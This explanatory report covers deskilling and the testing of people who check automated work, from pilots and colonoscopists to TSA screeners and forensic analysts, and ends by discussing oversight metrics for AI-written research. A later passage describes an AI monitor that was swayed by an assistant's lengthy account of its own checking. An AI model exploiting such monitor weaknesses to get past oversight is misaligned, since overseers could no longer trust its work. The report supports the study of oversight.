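In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of their position. Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014).

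Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew with the automation and then with parts of it off. The automation included the autopilot, which moves the controls, the flight director, which shows the pilot which control movements to make, and the flight management computer, which follows the planned route. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

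The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, although only two of them ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director off. When the pilots flew an arrival that way, they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities and missed seven of 48 assigned speeds. On autopilot they missed four of 48 speeds, a difference that was not statistically significant.

When pilots abandoned a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds if they steered by hand but kept the flight director and automatic throttle. They missed only two of 32 if they also flew without those aids. A drill that removes only part of the help may therefore give a different result from one that removes nearly all of it.

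Pilots had more trouble when they navigated by radio beacons, which none of them practiced, instead of the flight management computer. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a beacon and fly to it. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without errors. The pilots apparently remembered how to work the equipment but struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next.

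Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument faults, and then made three instruments or instrument systems fail.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
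| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't work out what it was in time. All five who failed to check another altimeter flew at the wrong altitude. During the airspeed failure, half the pilots set off the stall warning between 4 and 13 times. Similarly, a reviewer overseeing others' work who says a result "looks odd" has noticed a problem but still has to identify it. Pilots who had practiced handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

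The experiment had no baseline, so it can't show how much these pilots had declined. Nearly all of them reported solid early training and little recent practice, so Casner and colleagues inferred that the pilots had forgotten skills. Pilots of an earlier generation might also have struggled with a failure of every airspeed reading. The copilot in the simulator followed instructions but offered no advice, so the results describe individual pilots, and a normal crew might do better.

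About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow what the automation is doing. If so, overseers could stay competent by watching closely. But people who are easily distracted may navigate worse whatever their habits with automation, and 16 pilots are too few to separate the two explanations.

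Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about hand-flying. They measured how far pilots strayed from the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway, and long-haul pilots strayed farther. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. The two studies may disagree partly because they scored errors differently. Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation, whereas an average deviation can also reflect smaller losses of skill.

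Regulators have long limited the time a pilot can go without flying. Under the US rules that Casner and colleagues described in 2014, pilots could go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight, if they carried no passengers. The limit for flying on instruments, which takes more mental work, was six months. These limits are proxy indicators of skill because they measure activity, so a pilot who flies every week on autopilot counts as active. Casner and colleagues recommended practice with both the autopilot and flight director off, and more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosing faults. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggested targeted training for long-haul crews, or letting them fly some short-haul routes.

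### Doctors on days without AI

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence that this might be happening comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

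At the end of 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. For a larger trial, the centers turned it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how doctors performed on the days without AI with how they performed in the three months before it arrived. This was close to a well-designed drill because it had a baseline, a standard measure and real patients instead of a test that doctors could rehearse.

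The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the time afterwards (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex left the result almost unchanged.

But other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had almost doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and said the extra workload might explain the drop (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues attributed the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways the adjustment did not account for.

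The drop was also uneven. Detection rates fell most at the two centers where they had started highest, which could be regression to the mean. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors. If the five women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have been about 26%, so they account for roughly two-thirds of the decline.

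The detection rate with AI was also puzzlingly low. In the second period, doctors who had AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less than without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant. In earlier randomized trials, AI had raised the rate by about eight points on average. This is some reason to suspect that the patients or working conditions had changed. Budzyń and colleagues offered another explanation, which is that the trials may have overstated AI's benefit because doctors in them, too, had become worse on their days without it.

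Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Three months is a short time to forget something they had done for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that doctors who were used to AI became less motivated and less focused without it. They cited an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI. If inattention was the cause, the same doctors might have done well in a formal drill, because they would have been trying hard. Records of how long the doctors spent looking would have helped to test this explanation, but the centers hadn't kept any.

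The study drew several letters. In one with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may reasonably shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool takes over one part. They thought this was dangerous only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommended scheduled "AI-off" practice and separate audits of performance with and without AI. Replying to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

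Two later publications found no decline. For *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues spent three years following a center in Japan that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve when they worked without AI, and the others showed no significant change. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). As in Poland, they worked both with and without AI during the same period, so this is the closer comparison. But the center did not assign patients to rooms at random, and the doctors might have improved over three years anyway.

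*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group had changed significantly from its starting point. However, the data are still compatible with a fall to about 23% for the experienced group.

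The Norwegian result conflicts with the Polish one less than it seems to. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI before their final test, so any inattention may have worn off. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from using AI. If they mostly ignored it, they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

The detection rate may be a poor measure of skill. A letter about the Japanese results, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, along with more large adenomas. The letter attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. The differences are too large to be chance, but patients were not randomly assigned, so sicker patients may have ended up in the rooms without AI. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed,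 from 0.062 before to 0.063 after, so the overall decline may have been mostly in less dangerous growths.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found that only the Polish study gave direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI. Given the Japanese and Norwegian results, the Polish result is an early warning rather than an established effect.

### Programmers who learn with AI

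In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment on whether people learn less when AI helps them. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. They finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did worse on all three skills the quiz tested, which were finding errors in code, reading code and understanding concepts. The gap was largest for finding errors and smallest for reading code, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison. A likely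 reason is that programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while those with AI ran into a median of only one.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and identified six patterns.

| How programmers used AI | Number | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
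| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Programmers who used AI to understand the library scored about as well as those who worked without it, or better. But these groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Only the comparison between the two randomized groups shows that access to AI reduced learning.

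The experiment lasted about an hour and programmers received a flat fee, so they had less reason to learn Trio than they would on the job. The AI assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. Shen and Tamkin expected people to learn even less from AI agents that do more of the work themselves. Some participants seemed to realize what they had missed. Those with AI rated their learning lower than those without it, and a few said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

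In early trial runs, Shen and Tamkin also found it hard to keep AI help out of a drill. In one run, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform, where screen recordings let them confirm that people were following the rules. An organization that trusts its staff to switch off their AI might get excellent scores that don't show how well they work without it.

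### Losing a skill and never learning it

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practicing and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a beginner never becomes good. The Polish doctors already had a skill they could lose, whereas the programmers had never used Trio, so their low scores show only that they learned less. This problem also affects experienced staff. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years of experience, and those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

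Comparing people only with their own earlier drill scores will miss never-skilling. Suppose the agency has 16 veteran engineers who average 80% on its drill and four recruits who average 60%, for an overall average of 76%. Five years later, eight veterans have retired, and their replacements, who learned the job with AI, average 40%. Everyone else scores the same as before, so the individual comparisons show no decline, but the agency's average has fallen to 60%.

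To detect this, the agency can compare each year's recruits with earlier recruits after the same time in the job. The results also affect what it should do next, because veterans who are out of practice may need only a refresher, while the new recruits need to learn how joints behave for the first time.

The two problems are hard to tell apart in Norway's less experienced doctors. About 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so some improvement would have been natural, and it could have hidden a loss caused by AI. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies. Without a similar group that never used AI, it is hard to know how good these doctors would have become without it.

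### What drills leave out

Most drills test whether people can do a task, but overseers mainly have to check work done by others. A doctor who can find adenomas unaided may still accept a false mark from the AI, and an engineer who can calculate a stress may still approve someone else's wrong answer because it looks professional. The simulated instrument failures came closer to testing the ability to check, since pilots had to decide which readings to believe. Planting errors in work under review tests that ability more directly.

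Drills also work only for tasks that people can do alone in a reasonable time. The agency can ask an engineer to analyze one beam by hand, but nobody can work through a computer model of the whole platform in an afternoon. The agency could instead drill part of that work, such as choosing the end conditions or roughly estimating the answer. But as organizations give AI larger jobs, drills on small tasks will test less of the work their staff approve.

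A low score isn't always a problem either. Pilots who can't navigate by radio beacons are in danger only if they might have to. The agency should therefore drill its staff on tasks they would need to do if the software failed, or need to understand to notice when it is wrong.

Unaided work can also put other people at risk. If AI helps doctors find dangerous growths, patients examined without it may be worse off, which is one reason to use simulators. But people may try harder in a simulator because they know it is a test. The Polish study avoided this problem by looking at ordinary working days.

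One person's results are often too few to interpret. A hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before the change and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in one doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after. A hospital could pool its doctors' results to look for a general decline, but it shouldn't use numbers this small to decide which doctors had lost their skills.

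## Do planted errors show whether reviewers still catch faults?

A planted error tests whether people can check work, which most drills don't test. Someone puts a known fault into work under review and sees whether the reviewer finds it. For example, the agency with the water tank could take a correct beam calculation, change it to treat the ends as fixed when they should rotate, and send it to a reviewer among the week's real ones. An approval with no comments is usually ambiguous, but here it would show that the reviewer missed the fault.

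The catch rate is the share of faulty calculations that reviewers flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound ones that they flag. The agency needs both, because a reviewer who rejects every calculation catches every fault without distinguishing faulty work from sound work. It therefore has to plant some calculations that it knows to be sound.

### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. Suppose each calculation gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Faulty calculations look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer has to draw a line and flag whatever falls beyond it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is where the reviewer draws the line. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*,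 use this distinction to separate overseers who see the difference better from those who are merely more suspicious. The formulas are:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A reviewer with a lower c flags work more readily. The table compares two invented reviewers, then shows two ways Ben might change.

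| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Ben | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Ben, if he becomes reluctant to object | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Ben, if he loses skill | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

Ann catches more faults than Ben, but he is much better at telling faulty work from sound work. If 10 of 200 calculations are faulty, Ann will flag nine of them along with 95 sound ones, and the contractor will soon stop taking her seriously. Ben will flag eight of the faulty calculations and only 19 sound ones.

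Ben's catch rate could fall from 80% to 60% for either of two reasons. He might know as much as before but have stopped raising doubts, perhaps because a manager complained about delays, or he might have lost some of his ability to recognize faults. A course on structural joints would help only in the second case, and the agency can't tell from the catch rate alone which case it is in.

The formulas assume that the impressions follow normal curves of equal width. They also give no finite result when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, which happens often in small samples, so researchers apply a small correction.

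### Weapons at airport checkpoints

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) plants errors on a large scale. Its threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag and records whether the screener notices. This makes it easy to run many trials, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that airports had submitted incomplete data in every year from fiscal 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. TSA then analyzed several months of results and concluded in 2017 that the images helped to keep screeners alert but were of little use for designing training, because they appeared at random. Random insertion helps to measure the catch rate fairly, but trainers also need to know why screeners missed the images, which the catch rate doesn't show.

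Undercover testers also try to carry fake weapons through checkpoints. The government classifies most of the results. Fortune (2017) reported a failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80%, citing an ABC News source. The official summary by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) gives no rate and reports only that investigators found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures. Even if the 80% is right, screeners may not be responsible for all of the failures. John Roth, who was inspector general during similar tests in 2015, told Congress that those tests covered the whole system, and that technology and procedures had failed as well as people.

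Test results depend a good deal on who runs the test. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared tests run by local airport staff with tests of the same scenarios run by headquarters staff, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. At passenger checkpoints, the local teams recorded higher detection rates in all three six-month periods, and the gap was larger than TSA's own rules allowed. The auditors found likely reasons for the gap. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognized a test because the airport always used the same bag. Screeners passed every local test the auditors watched, but failed many of those run by headquarters. TSA had been reporting the local figures to the White House budget office as a measure of performance.

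TSA officials once circulated a description of an undercover tester to airports, compromising tests that the inspector general ran in 2006, according to Defense Daily. To guard against leaks, TSA's inspection office now tells the airport's security director about a test only just before it starts, tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round. It also discards results from screeners who have already faced the same item.

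After each miss, testers in TSA's other program had to record whether the screener lacked knowledge, lacked skill or hadn't treated the step as important. An organization worried about its expertise would want this information, but the testers told GAO that they chose one of the three causes by default after ruling out the others. The agency with the tank could instead follow up a miss by showing the engineer the clamped ends. If he sees the problem at once, he was probably rushed or careless. If he still sees nothing wrong, he doesn't understand the joints.

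The inspector general issued the latest covert-test audit in November 2025. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, so the managers who would have to retrain screeners or change procedures couldn't read it. By March 2026 the inspector general had received no formal response from TSA.

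### Fake evidence in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyzes evidence mainly for the city's police, publishes far more about its tests. Staff from a separate quality division invent a suspect and an offense, prepare the evidence, and deliver it to the police property room, so that it reaches analysts like any other case. The program grew until fake cases equaled about 5% of each section's monthly work (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*).

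Secrecy matters because people do better when they know about a test. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories missed things that were there, and reported things that weren't, more often on disguised samples than on declared ones.

Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the Houston laboratory submitted 973 fake cases and completed 901, all of which it judged satisfactory. But that record depends partly on how the laboratory defined "satisfactory". In one case, an analyst captured only parts of the text messages on a phone. In another, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a checked box asking for fingerprint work, so nobody did it. The laboratory changed its procedures after both cases but still counted them as satisfactory.

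A perfect score is also weaker evidence when the sample is small. The firearms section had completed only 25 fake cases of its own by then. Even if its long-run error rate on such cases were 11%, it would have about a 5% chance of getting all 25 right.

By June 2021 that section had reported 51 fake cases, again without a wrong answer. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) examined the individual comparisons in these cases in *Blind testing in firearms*. Examiners called the comparison inconclusive 31% of the time when two items came from the same gun (119 of 386) and 74% of the time when they came from different guns (106 of 143). Overall, 43% of comparisons were inconclusive (225 of 529). The paper gives 40.3%, which matches the result if 29 items that were unsuitable for comparison are included in the total (225 of 558).

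An examiner who answers "inconclusive" whenever a case is hard will never give a wrong answer. Some of the inconclusive answers were surely correct, because the laboratory included damaged bullets and guns that leave poor marks. But a count of wrong answers doesn't show how often the examiners reached a conclusion. A reviewer of beam calculations can likewise avoid mistakes by returning every calculation with a request to "confirm all assumptions", which neither catches the clamped-ends error nor misses it. The agency should score such replies separately.

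Houston also plants samples with no alcohol, which makes it possible to measure false alarms. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports 317 planted blood cases up to July 2018, 89 of them alcohol-free.

The quality staff also make mistakes. They once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs although the answer key listed only cocaine. Anyone who plants errors therefore needs to investigate surprising results before blaming the reviewer.

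Analysts recognized 51 of the 901 planted cases as fakes, about 6%. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would hold it. One examiner correctly suspected a gun because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before. The laboratory gives a Starbucks gift card for spotting a fake and charges $1 for a wrong guess. The reward gets analysts to report the giveaways, which the quality staff can fix, but Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that it also made analysts hyperaware of the program. If some analysts recognized fakes without reporting them, the true share is higher than 6%.

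Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a program needs at least two full-time staff. Supplies for the blood and urine section cost $28,901 in 2018, while those for firearms cost nothing. The program was still running in 2025, with about 150 fake toxicology cases and more than 70 fake drug cases that year, according to Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026). A law review article, *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, argues that programs like this could supply statistics that many forensic methods lack.

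### When faults are rare

Breast-screening services often use test sets instead, which are cheaper. In Britain's PERFORMS scheme, mammogram readers regularly examine sets of difficult cases with known outcomes. Chen, Taib and colleagues reported in 2023 that 552 readers caught 90% of cancers on average, with a false alarm rate of 24%, on two sets of 60 cases. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 2.0. Every reader sees the same cases, so a reader who is doing worse than colleagues is easy to find. But the readers know they are taking a test, and cancer is much more common in the test sets than in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has it.

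That difference matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same thing among experts, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

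In later laboratory experiments, Wolfe and colleagues traced most of the effect to the criterion. People who almost never find anything need stronger evidence before they report a find, so they also raise fewer false alarms. If a contractor improves and faults become rarer, reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of the faults that remain, even though they know as much as before. An organization could mistake this for lost competence. The same could happen as AI systems make fewer mistakes. The false alarm rate helps to distinguish a stricter criterion from lost competence, as it did for Ben.

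### How many errors to plant

Suppose the agency wants to know whether its reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 80% to 60%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates and p̄ as their average, the number of planted errors needed in each period is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

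The formula gives about 82 planted errors in each period for a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, about 294 for a fall to 70%, and about 23 for a fall to 40%. It treats each planted error as an independent trial, so the same number of errors provides weaker evidence if one engineer reviews most of them or the same fault keeps coming back.

An agency with 200 calculations a year that followed Houston's 5% target would plant ten faults a year. It would need more than eight years to reach 82, and as long again for the second period. Planting all 82 in one year would distort the result through the prevalence effect, because reviewers look harder when they find faults more often. If 2% of the real calculations are faulty, ten planted faults would bring the share of faulty work to about 7% (14 of 210), and 82 would bring it to 30% (86 of 282).

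No planting rate avoids both problems at a small agency. The most practical option is probably to keep the rate low and constant, and to pool results across reviewers or with other agencies that check similar work. With a constant planting rate, the catch rate may be somewhat too high every year, but a decline will still show. A yearly test set with the same mix of faulty and sound calculations would give faster results, but its catch rate shouldn't be mistaken for the one in daily work.

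### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Planted errors measure how well people find known faults. To estimate how many real faults remain, an organization can give the same work to two reviewers who don't confer and compare what they find.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with six in common. The first reviewer found six of the second's 10, which suggests that she catches about 60% of faults. If her 12 are 60% of the total, there are about 20 faults (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together the reviewers found 16 different faults (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain unseen.

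With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. An overlap of five would have implied 24 faults in all, and an overlap of seven about 17. The reviewers must also work independently. If the second had read the first one's comments and all ten of his faults were among her 12, the estimate would be 12, implying that no faults remained to be found. To keep its examiners independent, Houston's firearms section sometimes hides the first examiner's conclusions from the second. In eight of 40 such cases, the two examiners initially disagreed.

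Even reviewers who never speak to each other may miss the same things, because they had the same training or, increasingly, use the same AI tool. Suppose the work also contains ten faults in rotating joints, and neither reviewer understands them. They will find none of the ten, so the estimate will still be 20 when the true number is 30. The method therefore misses a gap in knowledge that the whole agency shares. A planted error about the joints would expose the gap, if someone thought to plant one.

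### People reviewing an AI's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026, *Looks Fine to Me*) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed the checks that participants ran before handing it in. In the other two it passed those checks but contained a silent defect, such as a violation of a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

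Participants caught and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the code. Thoroughness ratings were somewhat more informative than confidence ratings. Of the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the task where they caught it.

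The catch rate rose with self-described skill in Python, the programming language used. Beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is some evidence that planted errors measure competence and not just alertness. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Alertness also affected how many silent defects participants caught. They caught 12 of 24 when the defect came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second sample is small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the task. An organization that reveals a planted error should therefore wait before planting another, or it will measure people who are still on guard. The detection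 rate also rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

Four of the six tasks contained a defect, a far higher share than most reviewers would expect at work. The prevalence effect suggests that the same people would do worse there, but professionals reviewing a program they know well might do better.

Researchers have also planted errors to test AI systems that oversee other AI systems. Chen and colleagues gave five models an assistant's restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements, and always included the review that exposed the error. The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average. But as the assistant's account of its own checking grew longer, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Judged only by its catch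 rate, that model would have looked nearly perfect. The two Anthropic models barely changed. No humans took part, so human reviewers might react differently to a long account, perhaps by trusting it too much.

When a model rejected a bad recommendation, Chen and colleagues also recorded whether it did so for the right reason, which it did in 98% of cases. Tests of people should also record the reason, because an engineer who sends back the planted beam calculation over a typing error on page three hasn't caught the clamped ends.

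*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies signal detection to human overseers, and separates whether the signs of a problem were available from whether the overseer noticed them. If a reviewer fails to question the end conditions because they never received the drawings of the joints, the fault is in how the agency organizes its reviews.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss using such tests to check compliance with the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that overseers have heard about the danger of trusting AI too much, while an experiment could establish whether they detect its errors. Langer and colleagues warn that experiments are expensive and that results from one setting may not hold in another. Some questions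 also have no agreed answer. For instance, people define fairness in conflicting ways, so it may be impossible to plant an unfair decision that everyone would recognize as an error.

### Choosing faults and keeping them contained

A catch rate depends heavily on which faults the tester chooses. In the Python experiment, it ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI reviewers looked for one planted bug in each of several short programs. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and on how much recognizing the bug required knowing a rule from outside the code, such as how insurers count days when they divide up a premium.

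The clamped beam is a fault of that kind, since checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal it. If an agency plants only typing errors and wrong sums, reviewers who know nothing about joints could catch 95% of them. Real mistakes from the agency's own files make better tests. But staff who have lost an area of knowledge won't think to plant faults they can no longer recognize, so the agency should ask outsiders or retired engineers to write some of the tests.

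Planted errors can also damage trust. In 2021, maintainers of the Linux operating system barred contributions from the University of Minnesota after learning that researchers there had submitted deliberately flawed code to see whether reviewers would catch it. The reviewers had not agreed to take part. Houston's analysts know the program exists but not which cases are fake, and they can cite its results when they testify in court. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a programming course that put small, realistic bugs into AI-written code over 2,636 student sessions and gave students feedback on them. The stated aim was to make review a normal part of using AI without undermining students' trust in AI or in themselves. Reviewers at work are likely to be less forgiving than students if managers punish them for a single miss, and one miss is weak evidence of a reviewer's ability.

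The worst outcome is that a planted error ends up in real use. Houston keeps its fake fingerprints out of the state and national databases by inventing only property and other nonviolent crimes, whose prints examiners search locally. An internal check stops the fake DNA profiles from reaching the national DNA database. The agency with the tank could keep a sealed list of its planted errors and have a second person confirm that each one was removed, but people forget to check lists. Inventing a whole tank, with its own drawings and site number, is safer because nobody can build from the faulty calculation even if every reviewer approves it.

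## What is being measured or proposed for people who check AI work?

AI companies now have the water-tank agency's problem on a much larger scale. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The people who accept that code are its overseers, and one of them, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

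### Metrics for the oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics for companies that use AI to do AI research. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Oversight capacity is the ability to do this, which takes expertise as well as resources such as staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. The oversight gap is the demand minus the oversight the organization actually achieves.

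Suppose the agency's engineers could properly check 200 calculations a month, but managers in a hurry give them time for only 120. If AI produces 300 that need checking, 180 go without a proper check, and hiring more engineers won't close that gap if managers keep rushing them. Better AI tools might let each engineer check more, but engineers who leave the calculations to AI may lose the knowledge they need to check them. The number that need checking would also rise if AI produced more calculations, or fall if it made fewer errors.

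Four of the metrics concern people most directly. To measure how researchers spend their time, a company would install software that uses AI to sort their activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. If review time fell while output rose, that would be a warning. But the software would miss time spent thinking about a problem on the way home, and it would count an hour of skimming the same as an hour of careful reading.

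A company would also report the number and seniority of researchers on each team and estimate how their performance varies, for example from salaries or computing budgets. Chan and colleagues expect human labor to become more valuable before AI can do the whole job, because people will still be needed for the parts that AI can't do. So besides having the usual weaknesses of a headcount, this measure could hold steady or grow while the company's staff understand less and less of the work.

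Staff would fill in a short survey as part of the sign-off for high-stakes decisions, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. They would report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made recommendations that people adopted with little change, and how they oversaw the AI's work. Staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. A rise in recommendations adopted with little change would also be as ambiguous as a rise in approvals without comments.

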